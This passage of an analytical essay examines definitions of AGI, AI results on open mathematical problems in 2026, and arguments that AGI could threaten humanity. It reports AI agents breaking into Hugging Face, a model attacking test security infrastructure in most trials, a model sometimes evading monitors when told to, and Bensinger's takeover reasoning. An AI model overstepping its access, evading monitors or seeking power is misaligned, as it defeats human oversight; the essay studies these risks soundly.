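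In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt and AGI as an artificial scientist. Such a system has to plan and carry out useful experiments, which takes some independence and an ability to learn about cause and effect. Humans can't take part in the research itself. Of these definitions, Bennett's is the closest to the six steps, but it doesn't require any particular level of achievement, so a mediocre artificial scientist would presumably count.

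Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what physicists knew early in the twentieth century would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did. This would test the ability to form concepts. It is also a much higher standard than Bensinger's, since almost no human physicist could meet it.

The test would be difficult to run. The amount of text available from before 1915 is tiny compared with what developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might reflect too little training data instead of too little ability. Later text that leaked into the training data could invalidate a success. The testers would also have to decide what to ask. If they request a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit, they have already done part of Einstein's work, which was to see that these two problems belonged together.

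A system could plausibly meet one of these definitions and fail another. One that did the work of a million tireless but uninspired researchers might count as PASTA without passing Hassabis's test. A system would pass his test without being PASTA if it produced one theory as deep as general relativity but needed people to run every experiment.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Most of the public evidence about AI and science in 2026 comes from mathematics, where a proof takes the place of an experiment. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI and easy to assess.

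Claims that AI systems have solved open problems can be misleading. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, had not known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the summer of 2026 AI systems really were solving open problems. But Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, pointed out in a lecture that year that companies announced their successes without saying how often they had failed, what the attempts had cost, or how much mathematicians had helped.

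In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to supply the missing controls. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave five models one attempt at each. An attempt ended when the model had a complete proof or disproof in Lean, had spent $300 on computing, or had worked for 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human guidance, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers and use algebra software.

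A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but this cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the score. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
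|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can numbers be if every group of them has a different sum? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
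| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for networks that avoid a pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take *n* different whole numbers between 1 and *N*, chosen so that no two groups of them have the same sum. How small can *N* be? Powers of two work: with 1, 2, 4 and 8, every group has a different sum, and the largest number is 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to such savings, so that for some fixed *c* above zero

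*N* ≥ *c* × 2^*n*

however many numbers one takes. With powers of two, *N* is exactly half of 2^*n*, and the best construction people had found brought this down to about 22 percent. Astra proved that one can get below any positive percentage if *n* is large enough, so no such *c* exists.

Mathematicians had worked on this question for most of a century, so the result is hard to dismiss as a formality. Astra also does not seem to have recited a hidden solution. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

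Astra never solved 63 of the problems. Epoch AI tried 56 of these two to five times each, for 172 attempts in all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. That may be cheap for an important theorem, but Astra is still far from being able to solve any problem one chooses.

Having to write everything in Lean probably lowers the score, because a model might find a good argument and then run out of money translating it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

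The score also became outdated quickly. According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, with or without AI, and OpenAI's release that month accounted for many of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

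Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but this is not a reliable success rate because one group can contain several results, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many correct but dull solutions it left out or how hard the 4,000 problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

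OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign in a proof and adds that the company revised 14 other manuscripts. Few manuscripts were affected, but these counts cover only errors that had been found. About 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Specialists have to check the rest by reading the arguments, which takes months for a difficult paper. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

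How much people contributed is also uncertain. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But it didn't publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain a lot of mathematics. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

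Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the most striking results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and the other concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of this function that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One OpenAI manuscript claims that there are none with a real part above 7/8, and another gives a weaker limit of 11/12.

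This "quasi-Riemann" result has received more checking than most. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19 that human experts had unpacked the proof. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said three days later that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. The work draws on techniques that Dunn developed with Maksym Radziwiłł.

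In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays an article in the *Financial Times*, also cites a newspaper report that researchers had verified the proof. This is weak evidence for what would be one of the most important results in the history of mathematics. If the proof holds up, there will be no doubt that AI can help settle the hardest posed problems, though it will still be unclear how much of the work was Alpöge's.

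### Proofs that people have yet to understand

A proof in Lean removes most doubt about whether its steps are valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, and to judge whether the answer matters.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smooth flow, as described by the equations for the motion of fluids, can break down after a finite time. Its agents produced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models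 may have come up with two different proofs. So the problem may well be solved, but a mathematician who reads the paper isn't reading the proof that the computer checked.

The same result also shows how hard it is to say who did what. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents. OpenAI says that the group of agents that found the solution had received guidance and took about 88 hours. The company started after hearing a rumour that it later connected with work on the problem by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Even if the denial is true, the rumour may have helped OpenAI choose the problem by suggesting that it could be solved soon.

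Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as part of a wider issue of trust, since researchers may hesitate to use a company's tools on unpublished work. That would also make future claims harder to judge. The clearest evidence that a model found something by itself is a full record of what it had access to.

Interpreting results is another of the six steps, and people are struggling to do it as fast as the results arrive. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's Hodge result had simplified his own research by removing some technical complications. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Some mathematicians found the October manuscripts badly written, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he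 looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did.

Poor explanations are weak evidence about scientific ability. Human mathematicians have written correct proofs that took colleagues years to follow, and their work still counted as mathematics. A model might also get much better at explaining its proofs without getting better at finding them. The science-based definition depends more on whether the system can use what it has found, by seeing which other problems the method would solve and which features of the method are inessential.

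People did some of this work for Astra's disproof of problem 1. The proof constructs a sequence of matrices. While trying to follow it, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this a more natural way to see why it works. Finding a better way to represent a result often leads to new results. Astra may also be able to find better representations, but Epoch AI's test gave it no reason to, because the attempt ended once Lean accepted the proof.

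### Research without an answer to check

In early 2021 Nate Soares of MIRI suggested in a comment that really good theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". MIRI republished the comment in Bensinger's 2023 list. The best systems of 2026 are surely good theorem provers. Either Soares was right and a system that meets the science-based definition is now very close, or theorem proving is, like chess, a task that needs less general intelligence than people had thought.

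There are reasons to suspect the second. A mathematical hypothesis is either provable or not, whereas a biologist has to worry about contaminated samples, faulty instruments and chance effects. Mathematics also doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow, so an AI system can test thousands of mathematical ideas in a day.

A small study of AI research suggests how much difference this makes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

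Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers may have judged someone else's answer to their own question too harshly, but they were also the people best placed to notice if the work had missed the point. The results fit the division into steps fairly well, since the agents could build and run the tests but had trouble producing good research overall. Anthropic's agents did much better on the weak-supervision problem described earlier, but people had given them a scoring rule.

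The best-known 2026 claim of AI discovery in the natural sciences is in dispute. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a description that could fit almost any of the six steps. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already chosen the question and produced much of the evidence, and Claude's contribution was to explain or extend it. That could still be valuable, as many scientists have made their name by interpreting a colleague's data, but it doesn't show an AI system taking a problem in biology from a vague curiosity to a tested explanation.

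None of this comes near Bensinger's requirement that a system match smart humans at all the work they do in a physical science, including operating equipment. The best systems have probably passed the level he had in mind on posed problems in mathematics, since they have answered questions that Erdős could not, which the top 5 percent of people with doctorates don't usually do. But he asked for a field that requires understanding the physical world, and there is too little public evidence to say how close AI systems are in such fields.

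### Finding the question

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder in his own work than proving them. Litt describes his research as looking for the simplest situation that people don't understand.

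People have already done most of that work for an open problem on Bloom's list. Someone noticed the problem and stated it precisely, and in most cases decades of effort have confirmed that it is hard and worth solving. An expert then made a further selection to choose the 68 in the benchmark. A sceptic can therefore accept every result from 2026 and still maintain that people do the beginning and end of science, while AI systems have become extraordinary at the middle steps. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, similarly calls the purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created.

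That last argument would also deny people credit for their own discoveries. Einstein relied on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out decades earlier, yet we still credit him with general relativity. A better question is whether a system adds anything to the structures it inherits, and Benson-Tilsen's demand for originary concepts addresses this.

The unit distance result is the best evidence here in AI's favour. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Bloom, who has criticised loose claims about AI and Erdős problems, counts the disproof among a few solutions that he calls a watershed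 for AI in mathematical research. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats it as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions.

Applying a distant field to a problem differs from inventing a concept, but it is close to what many admired mathematicians do. The two are also hard to tell apart in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. Bensinger notes that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. If so, a system that never invented a concept could still move a field forward a great deal by finding what people missed.

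Solving a problem also involves some choice of problems. A long proof depends on intermediate statements that nobody gave the solver, and these are what Litt finds hard to discover. A system that proves a conjecture without guidance has to choose many smaller problems to work on and drop the ones that lead nowhere, though it doesn't have to decide that the conjecture itself was worth proving.

OpenAI's unreleased model may have started to do this too. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, it is no longer true that people choose all the problems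 in mathematics. But it is easy to build a system that generates odd questions, and the skill is in picking those whose answers will matter to other work.

It is unclear how developers would train that skill. In 2021, Karnofsky suggested that some AI judges could learn to assess a paper's originality from how later authors cite it. Other judges could learn to predict those assessments from the text alone, and then train a system that writes papers. This seems possible, but citations take years to accumulate and partly follow fashion. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof as soon as it has checked it, so developers get far more feedback on whether a model can prove a statement than on whether the statement was worth proving.

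## Why existential risk is part of the definition

The learning and science conditions describe abilities and don't mention harm. Benson-Tilsen includes harm through AGI's effects on the world, while Bensinger leaves it out of the definition and argues separately that AGI is dangerous.

The difference matters when somebody claims that AGI is an existential risk. If "AGI" means a machine that threatens humanity, the claim is true by definition, just as it is true by definition that carcinogens cause cancer. Someone still has to test a particular dye to find out whether it is a carcinogen.

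Because this definition of AGI includes threatening humanity, one must show that a system poses that threat before calling it AGI. The label then adds no further evidence of danger. It would be a mistake to call a system AGI only because it can learn new fields and do science, and then conclude that it threatens humanity because AGI does so by definition.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't argue this way. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives killing everyone only as an example of a very large effect, so its wording would also cover a machine that transformed the world for the better. He does think that everyone will die if AGI comes, because nobody has good grounds to believe any current idea would make such a machine safe. That is a claim about the world, since it could turn out to be wrong.

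One can also discuss existential risk without using the term "AGI". The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they doubt.

### What a worried forecaster needs to know

The best reason to put danger in the definition is that people who fear extinction want to know how long they have to prevent it. They can't learn this from the date of the first machine that can do most office work, because that machine might be harmless, or a deadly one might come earlier.

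The forecaster Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the research group Rethink Priorities, was once asked for his AGI timelines. He answered that he had trouble understanding what "AGI" refers to and didn't think it was the best way to think about risks from AI. He instead gave dates for AI that can autonomously cause existential risk, which he called the "minimal menace", a term from the AI researcher Caroline Jeanmaire. He gave it a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2035 and a 50 percent chance before 2054. These figures allowed for war or regulation delaying AI, and for something else wiping out humanity first.

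The idea of a minimal menace doesn't require an ability to learn or do science, so it fits the worry more closely than Benson-Tilsen's definition. But Wildeford admitted that he struggled to define this kind of AI too, and it is unclear how anyone could settle a forecast about it without a catastrophe.

Another difficulty is that whether a system counts as a menace depends on the world around it. Imagine a program that could design a virus deadly enough to end civilisation in 2030. By 2040, air filters and rapid vaccine production might have made the same virus manageable. The program would then no longer be a menace, even though it had not changed. It is odd for a measure of intelligence to depend on outside defences in this way, though it is reasonable for a measure of danger.

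### Why a single scientist is not a threat

Working scientists can learn new fields and do original research, but hardly any of them could endanger humanity if they tried. So a machine could meet the learning and science conditions and still be no threat. To threaten humanity, it would also need something like greater speed, many copies of itself, or abilities well beyond a human's.

Software might have all of these. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that an AI system doesn't tire, can run faster on more hardware, and can be copied along with everything it has learned. Raising and training another physicist takes more than twenty years, while a company only has to start another copy of the program.

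Bensinger expects STEM-level AGI to far surpass human scientists immediately or very soon after its invention. In his essay for MIRI, he gives several reasons:

- People are probably nowhere near the limit of what a mind can do. Narrow systems have often shot past the whole range of human ability at their task. In Go, AI went within a year from being unable to win a match against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the best.
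- Human brains are poorly suited to science. People can barely multiply two small multi-digit numbers in their heads, while a machine could hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in memory at once and see connections between them.
- Evolution never selected brains for science, but engineers can deliberately optimise a machine for it.
- Developers currently use far more computing power to train a system than to run it.

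The last point implies that there could be many copies from the start. Suppose training a system took 100 days and used as much computation as one copy would use in a million days of work. When training ended, the same computers could run 10,000 copies at once.

Bensinger adds that any one of these advantages could be enough by itself. All of them would have to fail for AI to stay at the human level long enough for people to adjust.

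This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop exactly at the human level. It is less convincing as an argument that machines will quickly surpass people in science, because an advantage only helps if it affects whatever is holding research back. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for generations, but they have not replaced physicists. A biologist who thought a hundred times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because it has exact rules and allows unlimited practice games.

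Copying, at least, is already happening on a large scale. Anthropic, for example, has about 30,000 agents. But how dangerous a group of agents is also depends on what each one can do, because running ten times as many won't supply an ability that the task requires and they all lack. Nate Soares, whom Bensinger quotes in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

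Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so thousands of them may overlook the same thing. And some work has to happen in sequence. Benson-Tilsen says that adding human researchers barely speeds up progress when each insight depends on the one before, and the same should hold for agents. Large numbers help most when a task splits into many independent attempts, such as searching software for security flaws.

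### Bensinger's five premises

A machine far better at science than any human might have no reason to hurt anyone. Bensinger uses five premises to argue from scientific ability to extinction.

1. Instrumental pressures. A STEM-level AGI that understands its situation, and doesn't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Value loading. STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
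3. High early capabilities. Developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. Conditional ruin. If there will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before somebody invents STEM-level AGI, then, given the premises above, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. Inadequacy. There will very likely be no such breakthrough in time.

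He presents instrumental pressures, value loading and high early capabilities as "strong defaults", meaning what will happen unless a breakthrough prevents it.

**Instrumental pressures.** Bensinger relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. Humans use resources and might interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. Bensinger uses "goal" to mean only that a system's outputs competently steer the world towards particular outcomes. The premise doesn't assume that machines will be conscious or hate people.

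In the MIRI essay, Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the plans that would achieve an enormously difficult technical feat, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. If one of these plans were picked at random, he thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most of them would involve gathering resources and removing threats.

The obvious reply is that developers train systems to prefer plans that people approve of, so the plans aren't random. Developers can also limit what a system does by itself. Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, that people could get nearly everything they want from "tool AI", which leaves important decisions to humans and has strict limits on what it can do alone.

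Some evidence also suggests that more capable models needn't be more unruly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Testers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a much better hacker, never tried.

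That is encouraging, but OpenAI was trying to train this behaviour out, and a model can't gain anything like control of the world in a hacking exercise. Bensinger also doubts that an AI built as a tool can remain one. Difficult science requires relentless focus on the few thoughts that matter, and he thinks it will be hard to stop a system that is this strategic about its own thinking from being strategic about the outside world too. A chess program is a partial counterexample, because it searches very selectively without becoming strategic about the outside world. But its hypothesis space contains only the board, whereas a scientific AI would have to think about the world, including its operators.

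Bensinger thinks it would be nearly impossible to give one of the first STEM-level AGIs all of humanity's core values. A critic can agree but argue that this standard is too high, because an AI doesn't need a complete morality to avoid exterminating people, and language models are trained on a lot of text about why killing is wrong.

Bensinger answers that an AI can understand human values without sharing them. A system can model people without being like them, just as a weather program can model clouds without being a cloud. He also points out that developers can't train an AI on real examples of it killing people, so they have to use substitutes and hope that what it learns carries over to real cases.

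So the disagreement is largely about whether good behaviour in ordinary conditions will last in conditions that nobody could test in advance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote while reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The drop in flags is probably a real improvement, but if models become harder to monitor, a low count will be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

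Bensinger supports the premise of high early capabilities with three claims: some early developers will be able to build a dangerously capable system, many others will soon be able to as well, and at least one of them will do it. He reasonably bases the last two on how quickly other companies caught up with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the first is harder to show.

Soares argues that thinking ability is the main thing an AI needs to gain overwhelming power. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, already build things molecule by molecule. An AI that understood protein folding well enough could use them to make tiny machines, he says, and it could use the internet to earn money and hire people to do physical work. Ribosomes show that molecular machines are possible, but designing new ones might still take years of failed experiments, however clever the designer.

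Bensinger acknowledges that the premise would fail if early systems weren't smart enough to take over, or if intelligence gave them no way to do so. He also agrees that it would help a great deal if dangerous capability took decades to arrive instead of his five years, because people could study weaker systems first.

Several AGIs might also keep one another in check. Bensinger replies that an AGI that doesn't value humans would have no reason to protect them from another AGI, and that such systems would probably cooperate against people if they had to. His reply assumes that value loading has failed in all of them. One trustworthy and equally capable system would make the outcome much less certain.

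**Conditional ruin.** Four fairly probable claims can add up to a conclusion that is not very probable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that no breakthrough comes in time, and also gives 90 percent to each of the three defaults, assuming that the others hold. The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If each premise is 80 percent likely, the probability of the conclusion falls to 41 percent. Either figure would be a terrible risk, but 41 percent is not "very likely". Bensinger anticipates this objection and says he could restate the argument in probabilities, or stipulate that a "strong default" means one strong enough to make the premise true. The stipulation would work, but it would make the other premises harder to establish.

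El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also treats the case for extinction as a chain, running from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and examines each link. Bensinger disagrees. He thinks things can go wrong in many ways and that survival needs a long series of things to go right. He has a point about the arithmetic, because multiplying the links' probabilities gives the chance of only one route to disaster. For example, a STEM-level AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly would refute his premises, but its owners could still use it to kill people. But showing that the total risk is high requires estimating the other routes too.

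Bensinger concedes that the inadequacy premise is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough could come and still be too small. He weakly predicts that there will be no breakthrough at all.

Aguirre is more hopeful about coordination, because the most powerful AI requires enormous amounts of specialised hardware. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. Governments could cap the computation that goes into a single system, and the chips could enforce the cap, for example by limiting how many other chips they connect to. But the United States and China, at least, would have to decide that they didn't want superintelligence. Aguirre also warns that better methods could undermine a cap. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed almost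 100 times the permitted computation would fit under the cap five years later.

AI companies have begun to ask for limits themselves. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the company said it would be better to give up on superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future. In 2023 Bensinger complained that neither the field nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously. That is less true now, but a company's call for limits falls far short of a global agreement.

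### A danger that doesn't learn

An AI system could also threaten humanity without learning new fields or doing science as people do. Benson-Tilsen's atom-searching program would be one example. A government could use it to make a weapon that nobody could defend against, or an engineer using it could accidentally start something that nobody could stop. The program wouldn't need to have its own goals or know that people exist.

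Leaving out the atom-searching program is a problem for the practical defence of the definition. If the definition is meant to cover whatever a person afraid of extinction has to watch for, the omission is serious. The minimal menace would probably leave the program out too, because Wildeford was asking about AI that acts autonomously. Benson-Tilsen accepts the gap and says that AGI isn't the only thing to worry about.

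There is still a good reason to treat AGI separately from narrow programs. Once people know what a narrow program can do, they can restrict access to it or control the materials it needs. A system that can learn any field could look for another way to cause harm whenever one is blocked, so no fixed list of precautions would be enough.

It is also uncertain whether the atom-searching program could exist before AGI. In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky says it seems unlikely that anyone will find an easy way to invent nanotechnology with "shallow thought" before AI learns to think deeply. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of natural proteins without a general ability to reason, but that is much easier than designing a working factory out of new molecules. The atom-searching program shows that danger doesn't logically require general intelligence, though in practice the two might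 still arrive together.

### Capability, disposition and opportunity

Calling a system a threat can refer to its capability, its disposition or its opportunity. Capability is what the system could do if it tried, and disposition is what it tends to try. Opportunity depends on its surroundings, including the tools it can use, the people watching it and the defences it would have to overcome. A brilliant AI that checks proofs in isolation has the capability but not the opportunity. The atom-searching program has only the capability, and whoever uses it supplies the disposition and the opportunity.

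AI developers have reason to set their danger thresholds mainly by capability, because they can test a model's capabilities before anything goes wrong. Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form as an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay deployment if necessary. Developers can apply such a commitment without deciding whether the model is AGI.

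OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a threshold of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general aim.

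In that August announcement, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests directed by experts, Astra also built an attack that could take over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

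OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that conclusion, because the rating covers only what the model can do. The company separately considered whether criminals might misuse Astra and whether Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop a task. These measures affect the model's disposition and opportunity to cause harm, but not its underlying capability.

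A Critical rating doesn't make Astra an existential risk. The rating concerns a single field, and a devastating cyberattack would fall far short of causing human extinction. It also provides little evidence about whether Astra meets the learning or science conditions.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons is closer to the science-based definition. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. A model that could do this from start to finish would have to be good at much of a science, including original work. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist.

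Anthropic has judged that none of the models covered by these assessments has reached CB-2, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, calls the decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1, and it later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The independent assessment notes that these decisions depend heavily on tests that take a lot of human work, which makes the tests slow and expensive to repeat. This is a problem when new models come out every few weeks.

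The companies that must obey these thresholds also write them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after Astra came close to the Critical level. Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so a model that met the old threshold might not meet the new one.

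### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre connects AGI with danger without making danger part of the definition. He reads the letters A, G and I as autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (being highly competent at mental tasks). A full AGI combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. No single human meets this standard, because covering every field would take a large group of experts.

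Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems missing one of the three are easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo is extremely capable, but narrow and easy to control. A system that answers hard questions on any subject but never acts on its own has generality and intelligence without autonomy. He therefore wants the law to impose the strictest liability on developers whose systems have all three properties, and lighter rules on the others.

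Aguirre's claim that the combination of the three properties is dangerous avoids the circularity problem, because none of the properties is defined as harmful and so the claim could be false. Unlike the learning and science conditions, it also explains why a machine that is good at science might be safe in one form and deadly in another.

Like Benson-Tilsen's account, Aguirre's doesn't cover every danger. The atom-searching program, for example, would be neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre recognises that tools can be dangerous in human hands, and gives the example of a person who uses AI to develop a weapon instead of hiring a team of chemists. He considers such risks manageable if access to the most powerful tools stays under control.

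Autonomy may also be the easiest of the three properties to add. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in other software, and he expects agency to reach the human level mostly through known techniques. A system that only answers questions today could therefore become autonomous without further training if somebody connects it to the right tools and lets it run.

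## How other definitions of AGI draw the line

The science-based definition comes from people who worry about extinction. A company writing a contract or a laboratory comparing two models needs a definition it can apply sooner and more exactly. The main alternatives measure economic output, performance compared with skilled people, scores on tests of human mental abilities, or success across every environment a computer could simulate.

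### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In principle, one could test this by listing the work that employers pay for, comparing AI with people on each kind, and checking whether AI does better on more than half of it by value. The result wouldn't depend on how the AI works or whether it can learn a trade that isn't on the list.

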